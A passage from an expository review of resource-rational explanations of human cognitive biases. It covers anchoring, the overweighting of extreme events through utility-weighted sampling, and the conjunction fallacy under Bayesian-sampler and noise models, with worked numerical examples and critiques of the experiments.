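These reasons are plausible, but they don't all belong to the same theory. People who trust the experimenter would treat the anchor as a hint, which is one of the rival explanations. The effort of finding a better number fits the resource-rational approach, but nobody has measured that effort in these experiments. Some evidence suggests that people are selective about which anchors they use. In one study, a provided number influenced estimates only when it was related in meaning to the question, and in others the bias was smaller or absent when people found the anchor implausible. Lieder and his co-authors leave open whether people choose their anchors rationally, and propose giving participants one relevant and one irrelevant anchor to see which they use.

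A reward learner would also need to know where a person's adjustment started, because anchors affect what people say they would pay for things. Depending on the starting point, the inferred value can be above or below the offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone writes down 80, the last two digits of her social security number, and then offers 40 dollars for a bottle of wine. Suppose also that she stops adjusting when 30 percent of the distance between her starting point and the bottle's value to her remains. If she started from 80, the bottle is worth about 23 dollars to her. If she ignored those digits and started from a 20-dollar bottle she remembered, it is worth about 49 dollars.

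## Availability and the overweighting of extreme events

People overestimate the probability of events that come to mind easily. Tversky and Kahneman described this availability bias in 1973, and psychologists have used it to explain why people overestimate the frequency of murders and other dramatic events and overreact to terrorism. People remember a bad car crash for decades but forget almost every uneventful drive.

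The bias covers two errors that can occur separately: overestimating how often an extreme event happens, and giving it too much weight in a choice. A homeowner who believes that one house in ten burns down each year has a false belief, but buying expensive insurance is a sensible response to it. Her neighbour may read that the risk is 1 percent, believe it, and still pay far more for insurance than that risk justifies.

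In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) derive both errors from a shortage of time. They argue that a person who can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding does best to favour extreme ones.

### Why a few representative samples aren't enough

Suppose a woman has a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000 and can insure against it for $30. She values money linearly, so losing $1,000 is 100 times as bad for her as losing $10. She should decline the insurance, because it costs more than her expected loss of $10.

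Outside the laboratory, people are seldom told the probabilities, and many decisions have far more than two possible outcomes. A person facing a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars might imagine a few outcomes, drawing each with its true probability, and average them. Lieder and colleagues call this representative sampling. The estimates are right on average, but five samples miss the loss 95 percent of the time, and the person then estimates the expected loss at zero. If the loss appears in the sample, the estimate is 200 dollars or more.

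So she declines the policy 95 percent of the time. That looks sensible at the current price, but she would decline just as often if the policy cost 5 dollars, half of what it is worth.

The problem is worse when disasters are rarer and larger. Lieder and colleagues consider risks, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, that have a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth minus a billion units, while every other outcome is worth between minus one and one. Taking such a risk loses about 1,000 units on average, but a person would need almost 700,000 representative samples to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster at least once.

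### The sampling rule with the lowest variance

Statisticians have a remedy for this, called importance sampling. They draw outcomes from a different distribution $q$, which favours the important ones, and correct for the distortion by weighting each outcome by its true probability $p$ divided by $q$. The estimate of the expected utility is then a weighted average of the sampled utilities $u(o_j)$:

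$$\hat{U} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j\, u(o_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{s} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{p(o_j)}{q(o_j)}$$

Any $q$ that covers all the outcomes will give the right answer if the number of samples $s$ is large enough. With fewer samples, some choices of $q$ are better than others. The expected squared error is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. As $s$ grows, the squared bias shrinks with $1/s^2$ and the variance only with $1/s$, so Lieder and colleagues look for the $q$ that minimizes the variance, which is approximately

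$$\text{Var}[\hat{U}] \approx \frac{1}{s} \sum_o \frac{p(o)^2}{q(o)} \big(u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u]\big)^2$$

The values of $q$ have to add up to one, so making one outcome more likely to come to mind makes others less likely. At the optimum no such shift reduces the variance any further, which requires $p(o)^2 (u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u])^2 / q(o)^2$ to be the same for every outcome. Taking the square root gives the rule:

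$$q(o) \propto p(o) \cdot \big|u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u]\big|$$

This is utility-weighted sampling. A person should imagine an outcome in proportion to its probability times how far its utility lies from the average.

In the insurance example, the average outcome is a loss of 10 dollars. Losing 1,000 dollars is 990 dollars from the average, and 0.01 times 990 is 9.9. Losing nothing is 10 dollars from the average, and 0.99 times 10 is also 9.9. Because the two products are equal, she should imagine the loss half of the time, although its probability is only 1 percent. The products are equal in any gamble with two outcomes, because if one outcome is 99 times rarer than the other, it is also 99 times farther from the average.

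The weights then correct for this. An uneventful outcome counts 99 times as much as a loss, so if she imagines one of each, her estimate is exactly 10 dollars. The table shows how often she buys at each price.

| Samples | Representative sampling, either price | Utility-weighted, policy costs 30 | Utility-weighted, policy costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% | 81% |
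| 10 | 10% | 5% | 83% |

She should buy at 5 dollars but not at 30. After five utility-weighted samples, she chooses correctly 81 percent of the time at each price.

### Where the remaining bias comes from

She still overinsures, because the correction only works if she has imagined both outcomes. If every sample is a loss, the weights cancel and she estimates the expected loss at 1,000 dollars. This happens half of the time with one sample and one time in 32 with five. She also buys insurance if she imagines four losses and one uneventful outcome, which give an estimate of 39 dollars. Her average estimate is 500 dollars with one sample, 44 with five and 14 with ten.

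She could avoid the bias by using the full weights and not dividing by their sum. A sampled loss would then contribute 20 dollars and an uneventful outcome nothing, for an average of 10 dollars. But she would have to know how far outcomes lie from the average overall, which a person with a handful of samples usually doesn't. If she divides by the sum of the weights, she only needs to judge how far each imagined outcome is from the average.

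The example also shows a gap in the derivation. The variance formula is an approximation for large samples, but Lieder and colleagues apply the rule to people who draw only a few. With five samples, the typical (root-mean-square) error of her estimate is 175 dollars under utility-weighted sampling and 44 under representative sampling. With ten, the errors are about equal, and utility weighting is clearly better only with twenty, at 6 dollars against 22. Her choices improve earlier than her estimates because, once an estimate is above the price, it doesn't matter how far above it is. So the case for utility weighting with very few samples has to rest on decisions rather than on the squared error that the rule is meant to minimize.

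### The published rule for choosing between two options

So far the woman has used the expected loss of 10 dollars to decide how often to imagine each outcome, although that is the number she is trying to estimate. The formula that Lieder and colleagues give for a choice between two options contains the same unknown:

$$q(O_1, O_2) \propto p(O_1, O_2) \cdot \big|u(O_1) - u(O_2) - \mathbb{E}[\Delta U]\big|$$

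Here $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the outcomes of the two options in the same imagined situation, and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta U]$ is the expected difference in utility between them. The paper replaces $\mathbb{E}[\Delta U]$ with zero, on the grounds that the person has no reason beforehand to think either option better.

This turns the weighted average into a count. The person imagines a few situations, notes which option would do better in each, and picks the one that does better more often. Insurance leaves the woman 970 dollars better off if the loss happens and 30 dollars worse off if it doesn't. She now imagines the loss about 25 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. She buys the 30-dollar policy about 25 percent of the time if she imagines one or two situations, and 10 percent of the time if she imagines five.

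Their model of utility is also more complicated than linear money:

$$u(o) = \frac{o}{o_{\max} - o_{\min}} + \varepsilon$$

The payoff is divided by the range of payoffs in the current context, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise in how the brain represents value. Lieder and colleagues borrow this from a theory that the brain adapts its limited signalling range to the values it currently has to represent.

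The explanation depends heavily on the noise. If the policy cost exactly 10 dollars, the loss and the uneventful outcome would come to mind equally often, the count would be even on average, and a person without noise would have no preference. Real people do have preferences here. They tend to gamble on improbable gains and insure against improbable losses, and to do the reverse when the gain or loss is probable, which psychologists call the fourfold pattern.

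Lieder and colleagues' model reproduces the overweighting of extreme events because noise can reverse a small difference between options but hardly ever a large one. For example, someone might choose between a 1 percent risk of losing 100 dollars and a sure loss of one dollar. In simulations where the 100 dollar loss doesn't occur, the gamble is better by one dollar, but noise makes it look worse 48 percent of the time. When the loss does occur, noise almost never hides that the gamble is worse. The errors therefore favour the sure loss, which is like buying insurance. More thinking creates more chances for these errors, so the model makes the odd prediction that people's risk preferences in such choices become less consistent the longer they think.

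When the simulation included noise, simulated people bought insurance 37 percent of the time when it was priced at 130 percent of its expected value. They also bought a 2-dollar lottery ticket, worth about one dollar on average, nearly half the time.

### Judging how often things happen

If people estimate frequencies from the same biased samples, they should overestimate the frequency of extreme events more than that of ordinary ones. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 2 dollars for accurate answers. The researchers excluded 22 people who failed attention checks.

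The more extreme people rated an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency relative to the true figure, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. An earlier version of the study, which Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) reported in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, found a correlation of 0.53. Participants estimated the frequency of murder at about 160 times the true figure and suicide at about ten times, but underestimated headaches by only 4 percent. There were exceptions, such as major injury or serious illness, which participants rated 85 out of 100 for extremity but did not overestimate.

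The extreme events on the list also tended to be rare. People who don't know how often an event happens may guess a middling frequency, which would lead them to overestimate rare events whether or not the events were extreme. News coverage of murders could have a similar effect.

In *Remembering the best and worst of times*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013) made extreme and moderate outcomes equally frequent. Participants chose repeatedly between doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two other doors worked the same way with losses. Afterwards, participants reported which outcome of each door came to mind first and how often each had occurred. More people thought first of the 40-point gain or loss than of the zero, and they overestimated how often the extreme outcomes had occurred. Neither rarity nor news coverage can explain this. The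 basic sampling model predicts the bias but exaggerates it. With values fitted to people's choices, the model predicts that they will judge the 40-point gain to have occurred 83 percent of the time, when the true figure was 50 percent.

### Choices between gambles with stated odds

When an experimenter states the odds, people can't be mistaken about the frequency, so any distortion must occur in the choice. Lieder and colleagues used data from the Technion choice prediction tournament, in which entrants fitted models to one set of gambles and then predicted how many people would take the riskier option in 60 others. Lieder and colleagues fitted three parameters: the number of samples per choice (10), the amount of noise, and the share of purely random choices (7 percent).

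The main rival was cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people distort probabilities. Another was the priority heuristic, a rule for comparing gambles one feature at a time.

| Model | Mean squared error | Correlation with people's choices | Majority preference correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-weighted sampling | 0.027 | 0.88 | 87% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.084 | 0.86 | 93% |
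| Priority heuristic | 0.144 | 0.65 | 81% |
| Prospect theory with random choice added | 0.012 | 0.92 | not given |
| Seven-parameter regression (tournament winner) | 0.013 | 0.92 | not given |

Utility-weighted sampling had a lower squared error than the standard version of prospect theory but predicted the majority's preference less often. This is probably because the randomness in the sampling model keeps it from making confident predictions that are badly wrong. The version of prospect theory with random choice is the fairer comparison, and it had less than half the error of utility-weighted sampling. Lieder and colleagues reply that they derived their model from a principle, while the more accurate models either were built to fit known effects or don't specify how people decide. This is a reasonable defence, though their model's predictions were also systematically too moderate. It predicted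 that 66 percent of people would take the risk on gambles where 79 percent did.

The same fitted values reproduce some classic inconsistencies in people's choices. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. When the 66 percent chance of 2,400 is removed from both options, most people switch, preferring a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. Utility-weighted sampling explains the first choice by the 1 percent chance of getting nothing, which takes up 42 percent of the simulated thoughts. After the change, the two large differences in payoff are simulated about equally often. The simulated majorities favor the same options as people do, but at 56 and 50.4 percent they are much smaller than the real ones.

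The model does better on preference reversals, in which people usually price a risky gamble above a safe one but then choose the safe one. People price a gamble by imagining its outcomes, so a large prize dominates. When they choose between gambles, they imagine the differences between them, which include the cases where the risky gamble pays nothing. In the simulation, 42 percent of people reversed their preference, compared with almost half in the original experiments. Two thirds of the simulated reversals went in the usual direction.

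The model doesn't explain some effects at all. In certain choices, people change their preference when the experimenter lowers the chance of winning each gamble by the same factor, but the model predicts that they always take the gamble with the higher expected value. Lieder and colleagues accept that people also distort stated probabilities in ways that don't depend on how extreme the outcomes are.

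### Sampling that depends on the time available

The rule for $q$ is the same whether a person has time for two samples or two thousand. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, object that this is only optimal for large numbers of samples, when the bias is negligible. They kept the bias in the calculation and minimized an upper bound on the whole squared error. With $d$ for the distance $|u(o) - \mathbb{E}[u]|$, their rule simplifies to

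$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{d}{\sqrt{s}}}$$

As $s$ grows, the second term under the root disappears and the rule becomes that of Lieder and his co-authors. When $s$ is small, the second term matters most for outcomes near the average, so a hurried person gives mundane outcomes a larger share of their thoughts.

In the insurance example, suppose losing 1,000 dollars counts as one unit of utility. The woman then imagines the loss 12 percent of the time if she expects to draw one sample, 15 percent if she expects five, and 24 percent if she expects a hundred. If one dollar counts as one unit instead, the figure for one sample rises from 12 to 49 percent. Expected utility theory doesn't fix a unit, so the formula gives no definite prediction until someone chooses one. The older rule doesn't have this problem, because changing the unit multiplies every distance by the same factor.

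Nobandegani and colleagues report simulations but no new experiment. With two samples per choice and prospect theory's curved utility function, their rule produced the fourfold pattern without noise. The older rule did not, though it does produce the pattern with noisy utilities. Each account therefore needs something besides the sampling, and the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other. The simulations also reproduced a related pattern, in which people prefer a sure million dollars to a 10 percent chance of ten million but often take the gamble when the amounts are small.

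They regard it as a strength that the fourfold patterns survive even if a person overestimates the number of samples by a factor of 100 million. But if the expected number of samples affects these choices so little, the choices provide little evidence about whether people adapt their sampling to it.

In a better test, experimenters would tell people in advance that they have either two seconds or a minute to decide, then ask them directly which outcome came to mind first. On the older account, the deadline shouldn't change the answer. If Nobandegani and colleagues are right, people who expect more time should more often think of the extreme outcome first.

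Choices could also help distinguish the two accounts if the experiment included very short, moderate and very long deadlines. Nobandegani and colleagues predict that, when choosing between a gamble and its expected value, people who draw one sample will behave much like people who draw very many. Lieder and colleagues predict that risk preferences become steadily more inconsistent.

### Choices learned from experience

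In everyday life, people mostly learn the odds from experience. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014) studied choices based on this kind of learning in *Extreme Outcomes Sway Risky Decisions from Experience*, using the same kind of doors as in the memory experiments. When the odds are stated, people usually avoid risk for gains and accept it for losses, but in these experiments they took more risks for gains than for losses.

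The researchers explain this by an extreme-outcome rule, under which people overweight the best and worst outcomes in the current context. When gains and losses are mixed, the best outcome is the 40-point gain, which makes the risky gain door attractive, and the worst is the 40-point loss, which makes the risky loss door unattractive.

Two of their four experiments tested whether context matters. In one, they added doors with outcomes twice as large, so that 40 points was no longer extreme. The difference in risk-taking between the original gain and loss doors became much smaller, although the choices were the same as before. In the other, one group saw only gains and another saw only losses. Both groups took more risks when the risky door's better outcome was extreme than when its worse outcome was.

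Prospect theory has difficulty explaining this because every risky outcome had a probability of one half. In the original version, an outcome's weight depends only on its probability, so two outcomes that each have a 50 percent chance get the same weight. In the cumulative version, the weight can also depend on how extreme the outcome is, but not in gambles with only two outcomes. Utility-weighted sampling reproduced the main effects of all four experiments with a single pair of fitted values, and its predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's choices.

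The overweighting also seems to last. In *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, Guo, Simonsen and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in which 277 people waited up to seven days between learning the outcomes and making the choices that counted.

### Knowing what is extreme before thinking of it

To oversample extreme outcomes, the mind needs some way to know which outcomes are extreme before it samples them. If it had to examine every outcome to find out, sampling would save no effort.

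Lieder and colleagues answer that the sorting happens earlier, when people store their memories. In their model, every time someone picks option $a$ and gets outcome $o$, the link between the two grows by an amount that depends on how surprising the outcome was:

$$w_{a,o} \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\big(w_{a,o} + \alpha\,|r(o) - \bar{r}|\big)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value of the outcome, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent values, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\gamma$ is a rate of forgetting. The links from $a$ to other outcomes only fade slightly. When the person later considers $a$, each outcome comes to mind in proportion to the strength of its link.

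Suppose the woman in the insurance example has gone uninsured 100 times and suffered one loss, that she forgets nothing, and that her running average has settled at a loss of 10 dollars. Each uneventful occasion was 10 dollars from the average, so with a learning rate of one, the 99 of them together give a link of strength 990. The single loss was 990 dollars from the average and gives a link of the same strength. When she next considers going uninsured, the two outcomes are therefore equally likely to come to mind, as the sampling rule requires, without her having to search for the extreme one.

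In Madan and colleagues' data, people with a stronger memory bias towards extreme outcomes also showed a stronger bias in their choices. Lieder and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't establish that the memory bias causes the bias in choices. Lieder and colleagues also tested the learning model on the Technion tournament for learned choices, where it predicted the majority's preference in 90 percent of problems. Its squared error was 0.012, compared with about 0.006 for the most accurate competing model, in which people recall similar past cases.

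The fitted values are harder to believe. In one experiment where the best possible outcome was 40 points, the fit implies that participants began by expecting an average of 560. With that expectation, the model no longer overestimated how often the 40-point gain occurred. In another experiment, the fitted model attributes 64 percent of choices to chance. The fitted number of samples ranges from one to ten across the data sets. As with anchoring, the fits show only that these biases could be resource-rational in principle, which Lieder and colleagues concede.

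The learning mechanism also has no effect on outcomes that a person has never experienced. Among people who take the woman's risk 100 times, 37 percent never suffer the loss. They have no memory of it to strengthen, so the model predicts that they won't think of it. This fits a well-known finding that people tend to underweight rare outcomes when they learn the odds from experience. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* tested outcomes that were both rare and extreme, which is closest to the insurance case, and found that people underweighted them less than is usual for rare outcomes. Extremity thus seems to reduce the underweighting without producing the overweighting that people show when the odds are stated.

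When a gamble's odds are stated, memory does little to explain how people find the extreme outcome. Lieder and colleagues suggest that large differences between payoffs attract attention. But people have to compare the payoffs to notice which differences are large, and the analysis doesn't count the time this takes. With only two outcomes, multiplying 1,000 by 0.01 would be about as quick as comparing the payoffs. Lieder and colleagues reply that people rarely see lists of payoffs and odds outside the laboratory and probably reuse strategies that suit ordinary decisions. If so, the bias in these gambles is a habit carried over from those decisions and may be a poor use of time in the gambles themselves.

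The learning rule predicts that the outcomes a person overweights will depend on what they expected at the time. Someone who expected a large reward and got nothing should store that outcome strongly and later overweight it, while someone who expected nothing should hardly store it at all. Experimenters could test this without measuring anyone's thinking time.

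## The conjunction fallacy and other errors in probability judgment

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman named Linda to people and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice. In some versions of the task, more than 80 percent of people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This ranking can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call the error of judging "A and B" more likely than "A" the conjunction fallacy.

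How often people commit the conjunction fallacy depends on the question. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews experiments in which people bet on such statements, or could also choose "A but not B", and the rate was between 10 and 50 percent. When people estimated how many women like Linda fit each statement, the rate was usually between 20 and 40 percent.

People also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, so their estimates are too close to one half. Their judgments also depend on how a question unpacks an event into examples. If they separately judge the probability of death from heart attack, from cancer and from other natural causes, their answers usually add up to more than their estimate for "natural causes". If a single question lists the examples, the estimate can rise when the examples are likely and fall when they are unlikely.

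*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives most of these errors from one formula, whereas a catalog of biases would need an entry for each.

### Correcting for a small sample

On this account, people judge a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting how often the event happens. Someone at a village fair may wonder how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stick. If she imagines a single throw and it succeeds, the raw proportion is 100 percent, but a sensible person would allow for the small sample and estimate a lower probability.

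In the Bayesian sampler, she does this with a prior, in this case an expectation about what probabilities are usually like. If $S$ of her $N$ samples contain the event, her estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{S + b}{N + 2b}$$

This is the same as adding $b$ imaginary successes and $b$ imaginary failures to the count. With $b = 1$, which treats all probabilities from zero to one as equally likely beforehand, one successful throw gives an estimate of two thirds. If the event's probability according to everything she knows is $p$, then $S$ is $Np$ on average, and her average estimate is

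$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = \frac{Np + b}{N + 2b}$$

The fewer samples a person has, the closer their probability estimate is to one half. Zhu and colleagues' model would predict no conjunction fallacy on average if people drew equally many samples for every question. The model therefore allows for people drawing fewer samples for conjunctions, because they have to check two things about each imagined case.

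As an example with invented numbers, suppose a woman draws ten samples to judge whether a random winter day will be icy, but only four to judge whether it will be icy and frosty.

| Event | Probability given all she knows | Samples | Average estimate, $b = 1$ | Average estimate, $b = 0.27$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 10% | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| Icy and frosty | 8% | 4 | 22% | 13% |

With $b = 1$ she commits the conjunction fallacy on average. Her individual judgments vary because she draws new samples for each question. She rates the conjunction higher 52 percent of the time, rates the two equally 29 percent, and gets the order right 19 percent. If she drew ten samples for both, she would still commit the fallacy by chance 28 percent of the time.

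The last column uses a prior that Zhu and colleagues estimated from language. They combined counts of how often phrases such as "likely" and "fair chance" describe probabilities in a large collection of British texts with the numbers people attach to those phrases. The best fit was $b = 0.27$. It is desirable that this value comes from outside the judgments they wanted to explain, but it shrinks the average fallacy in this example from five percentage points to one. When they fitted the model to people's judgments, they let $b$ take any value between zero and one.

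### What is optimal about it

The correction is the best one available if the prior is right. If true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the raw proportion from four samples is 20 percentage points, and the correction reduces it to 17. These figures average over all events, and the correction can increase the error for rare ones. For "icy and frosty", it raises the typical error from 14 points to 17.

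Applying the same prior to every question has a more serious problem. If all probabilities are equally likely for "icy and frosty" and for "icy but not frosty", they can't all be equally likely for "icy", which is the sum of the two. A person with consistent expectations would start with a lower expectation for a conjunction. In the example, she could add half an imaginary success and one and a half imaginary failures for "icy and frosty". Her average estimate would then be 14 percent, below the 17 percent for "icy", so her average estimates would no longer show the fallacy.

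Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency and concede that the consistent prior needs no complicated calculation. They suggest that people may use a single prior because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or compound. For example, it may be unclear whether knocking off the coconut counts if the coconut breaks. This may well be true, but their explanation of the conjunction fallacy then depends on an extra assumption. A full derivation would have to show that telling simple events from compound ones takes more effort than the benefit justifies.

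The number of samples is also an assumption. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future work could derive it from the time sampling takes, as Vul and colleagues did for decisions, but in their own fits $N$ is a free parameter, with a second one for conjunctions. If samples take longer for conjunctions, a person should probably draw fewer of them, so the direction of the difference makes sense, but the specific values of ten and four don't follow from the theory. The theory specifies what a person should do with a given number of samples, but not how much thinking she should do.

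These free parameters make it easy to fit the Linda result but hard to explain it. If "bank teller" has a probability of 2 percent, ten samples will include no bank teller 82 percent of the time, which gives an estimate of 8 percent. If the conjunction is judged from only four samples, its estimate can't be lower than 17 percent. The fallacy rate is therefore above 80 percent, as in the original experiment. But with the same numbers, "bank teller and lottery winner" would be judged likelier than "bank teller" just as often. In experiments, the fallacy is more common when one part of the conjunction is much likelier than the other, as "feminist" is for Linda.

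People also commit the fallacy more often when they compare two statements than when they estimate the probability of each. This is odd, because in a comparison they could use the same imagined Lindas for both statements. Every feminist bank teller they imagined would then count as a bank teller too, and the fallacy couldn't occur. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only a tally of their samples, so they have to draw new ones for the second statement, and that they draw fewer samples for a choice than for an estimate. Their experiments collected only estimates, so they don't test this explanation.

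### Misreading memories

Costello and Watts had already explained the pull towards one half without any prior. In their model, a person estimates how often it is icy by going through remembered days and counting the icy ones. She misreads each day with a small probability $d$, taking an icy day for an ice-free one or the reverse. Her average estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = (1 - 2d)\,p + d$$

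The errors raise the estimate when icy days are rare, because there are many more ice-free days to misread as icy, and lower it when icy days are common.

This is the same average as the Bayesian sampler's if

$$d = \frac{b}{N + 2b}$$

because $1 - 2d$ is then $N/(N+2b)$. In the weather example, ten samples with $b = 1$ correspond to misreading one day in twelve, and four samples to misreading one in six. The estimates are again 17 and 22 percent. An experimenter who looked only at the averages for such questions couldn't tell whether the woman was hedging sensibly or had a bad memory.

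In the 2012 version of the noise model, $d$ is the same for all events. A conjunction then can't be rated higher on average than either of its parts, so the fallacy happens only by chance, at most half of the time. Costello and Watts think flaws in the task inflated the Linda rate. In their two experiments on Irish weather, people committed the fallacy in 49 and 46 percent of cases, just under the 50 percent limit. Costello and Watts later allowed more misreading for conjunctions, which removes the limit and plays the same role as the smaller sample in the other model.

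Their best evidence comes from sums in which the noise should cancel. Probability theory requires that

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Each of the four estimates is biased, but two are added and two are subtracted, so the biases cancel if $d$ is the same for all of them. Across 83 people and 12 pairs of weather events, the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, although the same people committed fallacies about half of the time. If people judged conjunctions by an unrelated shortcut, such as how well a description fits a stereotype, we would have no reason to expect a sum this close to zero.

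In the second experiment, with 66 people, the sum averaged −3.90, and another sum averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts's model predicted zero for each sum separately, but they pooled the two and reported a mean of −0.01, in which the deviations cancel out. Each mean is more than three standard errors from zero if one treats all the judgments as independent. The deviations are small, and extra noise for conjunctions could account for them.

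Costello and Watts also estimated each person's $d$ from sums in which some noise is left over, and found that people with a higher $d$ committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation comes from how $d$ was estimated. Several of those sums add the estimate for "A and B" and subtract the estimate for "A", so anyone who overrates conjunctions, for whatever reason, will get a high $d$.

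### Attempts to separate the two accounts

The accounts differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a frosty day is also icy. In the noise model, a person counts the days she reads as both frosty and icy, then divides by the number she reads as frosty, so misreading affects both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only frosty days and corrects the proportion of icy ones as usual.

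The difference can be large. Suppose that in the earlier example frost and ice each occur on 10 percent of days, so 80 percent of frosty days are icy. With ten samples and $b = 1$, the Bayesian sampler gives an average estimate of 75 percent. The noise model with the matching $d$ gives 46 percent, because many of the days she reads as frosty had no frost.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with combinations of judgments. For instance, a person can estimate the probability of ice by judging it separately for frosty and frost-free days, then weighting each judgment by how common those days are. In the noise model, the result matches the person's direct estimate on average. In the Bayesian sampler, it is higher than the direct estimate for rare events that tend to occur together (21 versus 17 percent in this example) and lower for common ones.

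In one experiment, 59 students judged the pairs "icy" and "frosty", which are rare, and "normal" and "typical", which are common. Seven of eight combinations of their judgments deviated from zero in the direction that the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also fitted the average judgments best for 40 students, and the noise model did for 18. In an earlier experiment, 84 students judged two less closely related pairs, "cold" and "rainy", and "windy" and "cloudy". The deviations mostly disappeared, as both models predict, and the Bayesian sampler fitted best for 52 students. Zhu and colleagues left a strongly related pair from this experiment, "warm" and "snowy", out of the analysis.

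The evidence for the Bayesian sampler is weaker in people's individual answers than in each person's averages. It fitted the individual answers better than the noise model only when the number of samples was capped at about 17. When more samples were allowed, the models did equally well in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted more people in the second. People also round their answers to multiples of five, which Zhu and colleagues think may favour the noise model.

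Even the result for averages doesn't quite settle whether the bias comes from a prior or from noise. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, one could change the noise model so that people imagine only frosty days and then misread some of them. Its average estimates of conditional probabilities would then match the Bayesian sampler's too. So the experiments are evidence about how people handle the word "if". Zhu and colleagues also suggest that evolution might have left some noise in memory because it improves estimates from small samples. In that case, both accounts would be partly right.

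Extreme answers should be more informative. With four samples and $b = 1$, the Bayesian sampler can't produce an answer below 17 or above 83 percent, but someone who misreads a few memories will still sometimes answer zero. Another test would be to have people think for longer. With 100 samples, the woman's average estimate for "icy" falls to 11 percent in the Bayesian sampler. In the noise model it stays at 17 percent however many days she goes through, unless she also reads them more carefully.

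This second difference matters for reward inference. Suppose the woman pays 20 dollars for a bet that returns 100 dollars if the day is icy and frosty. A learner that assumes she put the chance at 8 percent will infer that she enjoys gambling. Under either account, she may instead have estimated the chance at 22 percent and judged the bet worth its price. But only the Bayesian sampler implies that she would offer less for the bet after more thought.

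Researchers have also applied these models to AI systems. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) uses both to interpret human-like errors in language models. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* considers noise and sampling alongside a third approach, quantum probability, which borrows only the mathematics of quantum physics. In that approach, thinking about one question can change the answer to the next, so the order matters. The basic Bayesian sampler has no such order effect.

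### Searching for possibilities and stopping early

Giving examples within a single question can lower people's estimates, and neither a prior nor misreading explains why. "A gastrointestinal disease" and "gastroenteritis, stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease" are the same event, so $p$ is the same for both. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, attribute the effect to how people search for possibilities.

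Their model uses the same random walk as the account of anchoring, with the same rule for accepting a move, but the walk moves between hypotheses, usually similar ones, instead of between numbers. A person's probability estimate for a category is the share of her search spent inside it. Examples in the question act as anchors because the search begins with them.

An invented example shows how this can push estimates in both directions. Someone knows that a room contains a pillow and estimates the probability that a hidden object's name starts with A. The object could be an armchair (30 percent), an arch (1 percent), or a lamp, a bed or a rug (23 percent each), so the correct probability is 31 percent. Each time, she considers one of the other four objects at random.

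- If the question mentions an armchair, she starts there. She rejects almost a quarter of the moves to a lamp, bed or rug, because they are less probable. After one proposed move, the chance that she still has an object with A in mind is 43 percent.
- If the question mentions an arch, every alternative is more probable, so she accepts whatever comes to mind. Three of the four alternatives don't start with A, and the chance is only 25 percent.

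After two moves the figures are 33 and 30 percent. With only five objects, the effect of the starting point fades quickly, but a real search covers far more possibilities.

Dasgupta and colleagues show by simulation that the same mechanism produces stranger effects. In an invented medical example with eight diseases, they gave the model the information that the patient's grandmother had had stomach cancer. This evidence made a gastrointestinal disease slightly more probable, but the model's estimate for such diseases fell because its search now started from an unlikely one. Psychologists have found this pattern in people and call it the weak evidence effect.

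In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online imagined that a friend had named one object in a scene, such as a table, and judged how likely the scene was to contain another object starting with a certain letter. Some questions gave only the letter C. Others listed either "chair, computer, curtain" or "cannon, cow, canoe" before adding "or any other object starting with a C". Each person answered three questions of each type and had 20 seconds per question.

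Likely examples raised the estimates and unlikely ones lowered them. Both effects were clear ($t = 4.53$ and $t = -4.97$), at roughly 0.6 standard deviations of the differences between conditions. "Starting with C" is a precise category, so this result avoids a reasonable worry about earlier studies, that people take examples as a hint about what a vague category includes.

The experiment supports the idea that examples set the starting point of a search, but it gives less support to the other parts of the model. Dasgupta and colleagues took the probabilities of objects from a database of labelled photographs and didn't adjust them to the participants' answers, which is a strength. But when they fitted the model, they let the search jump to any hypothesis with equal probability, so the fit doesn't test whether people search by small moves.

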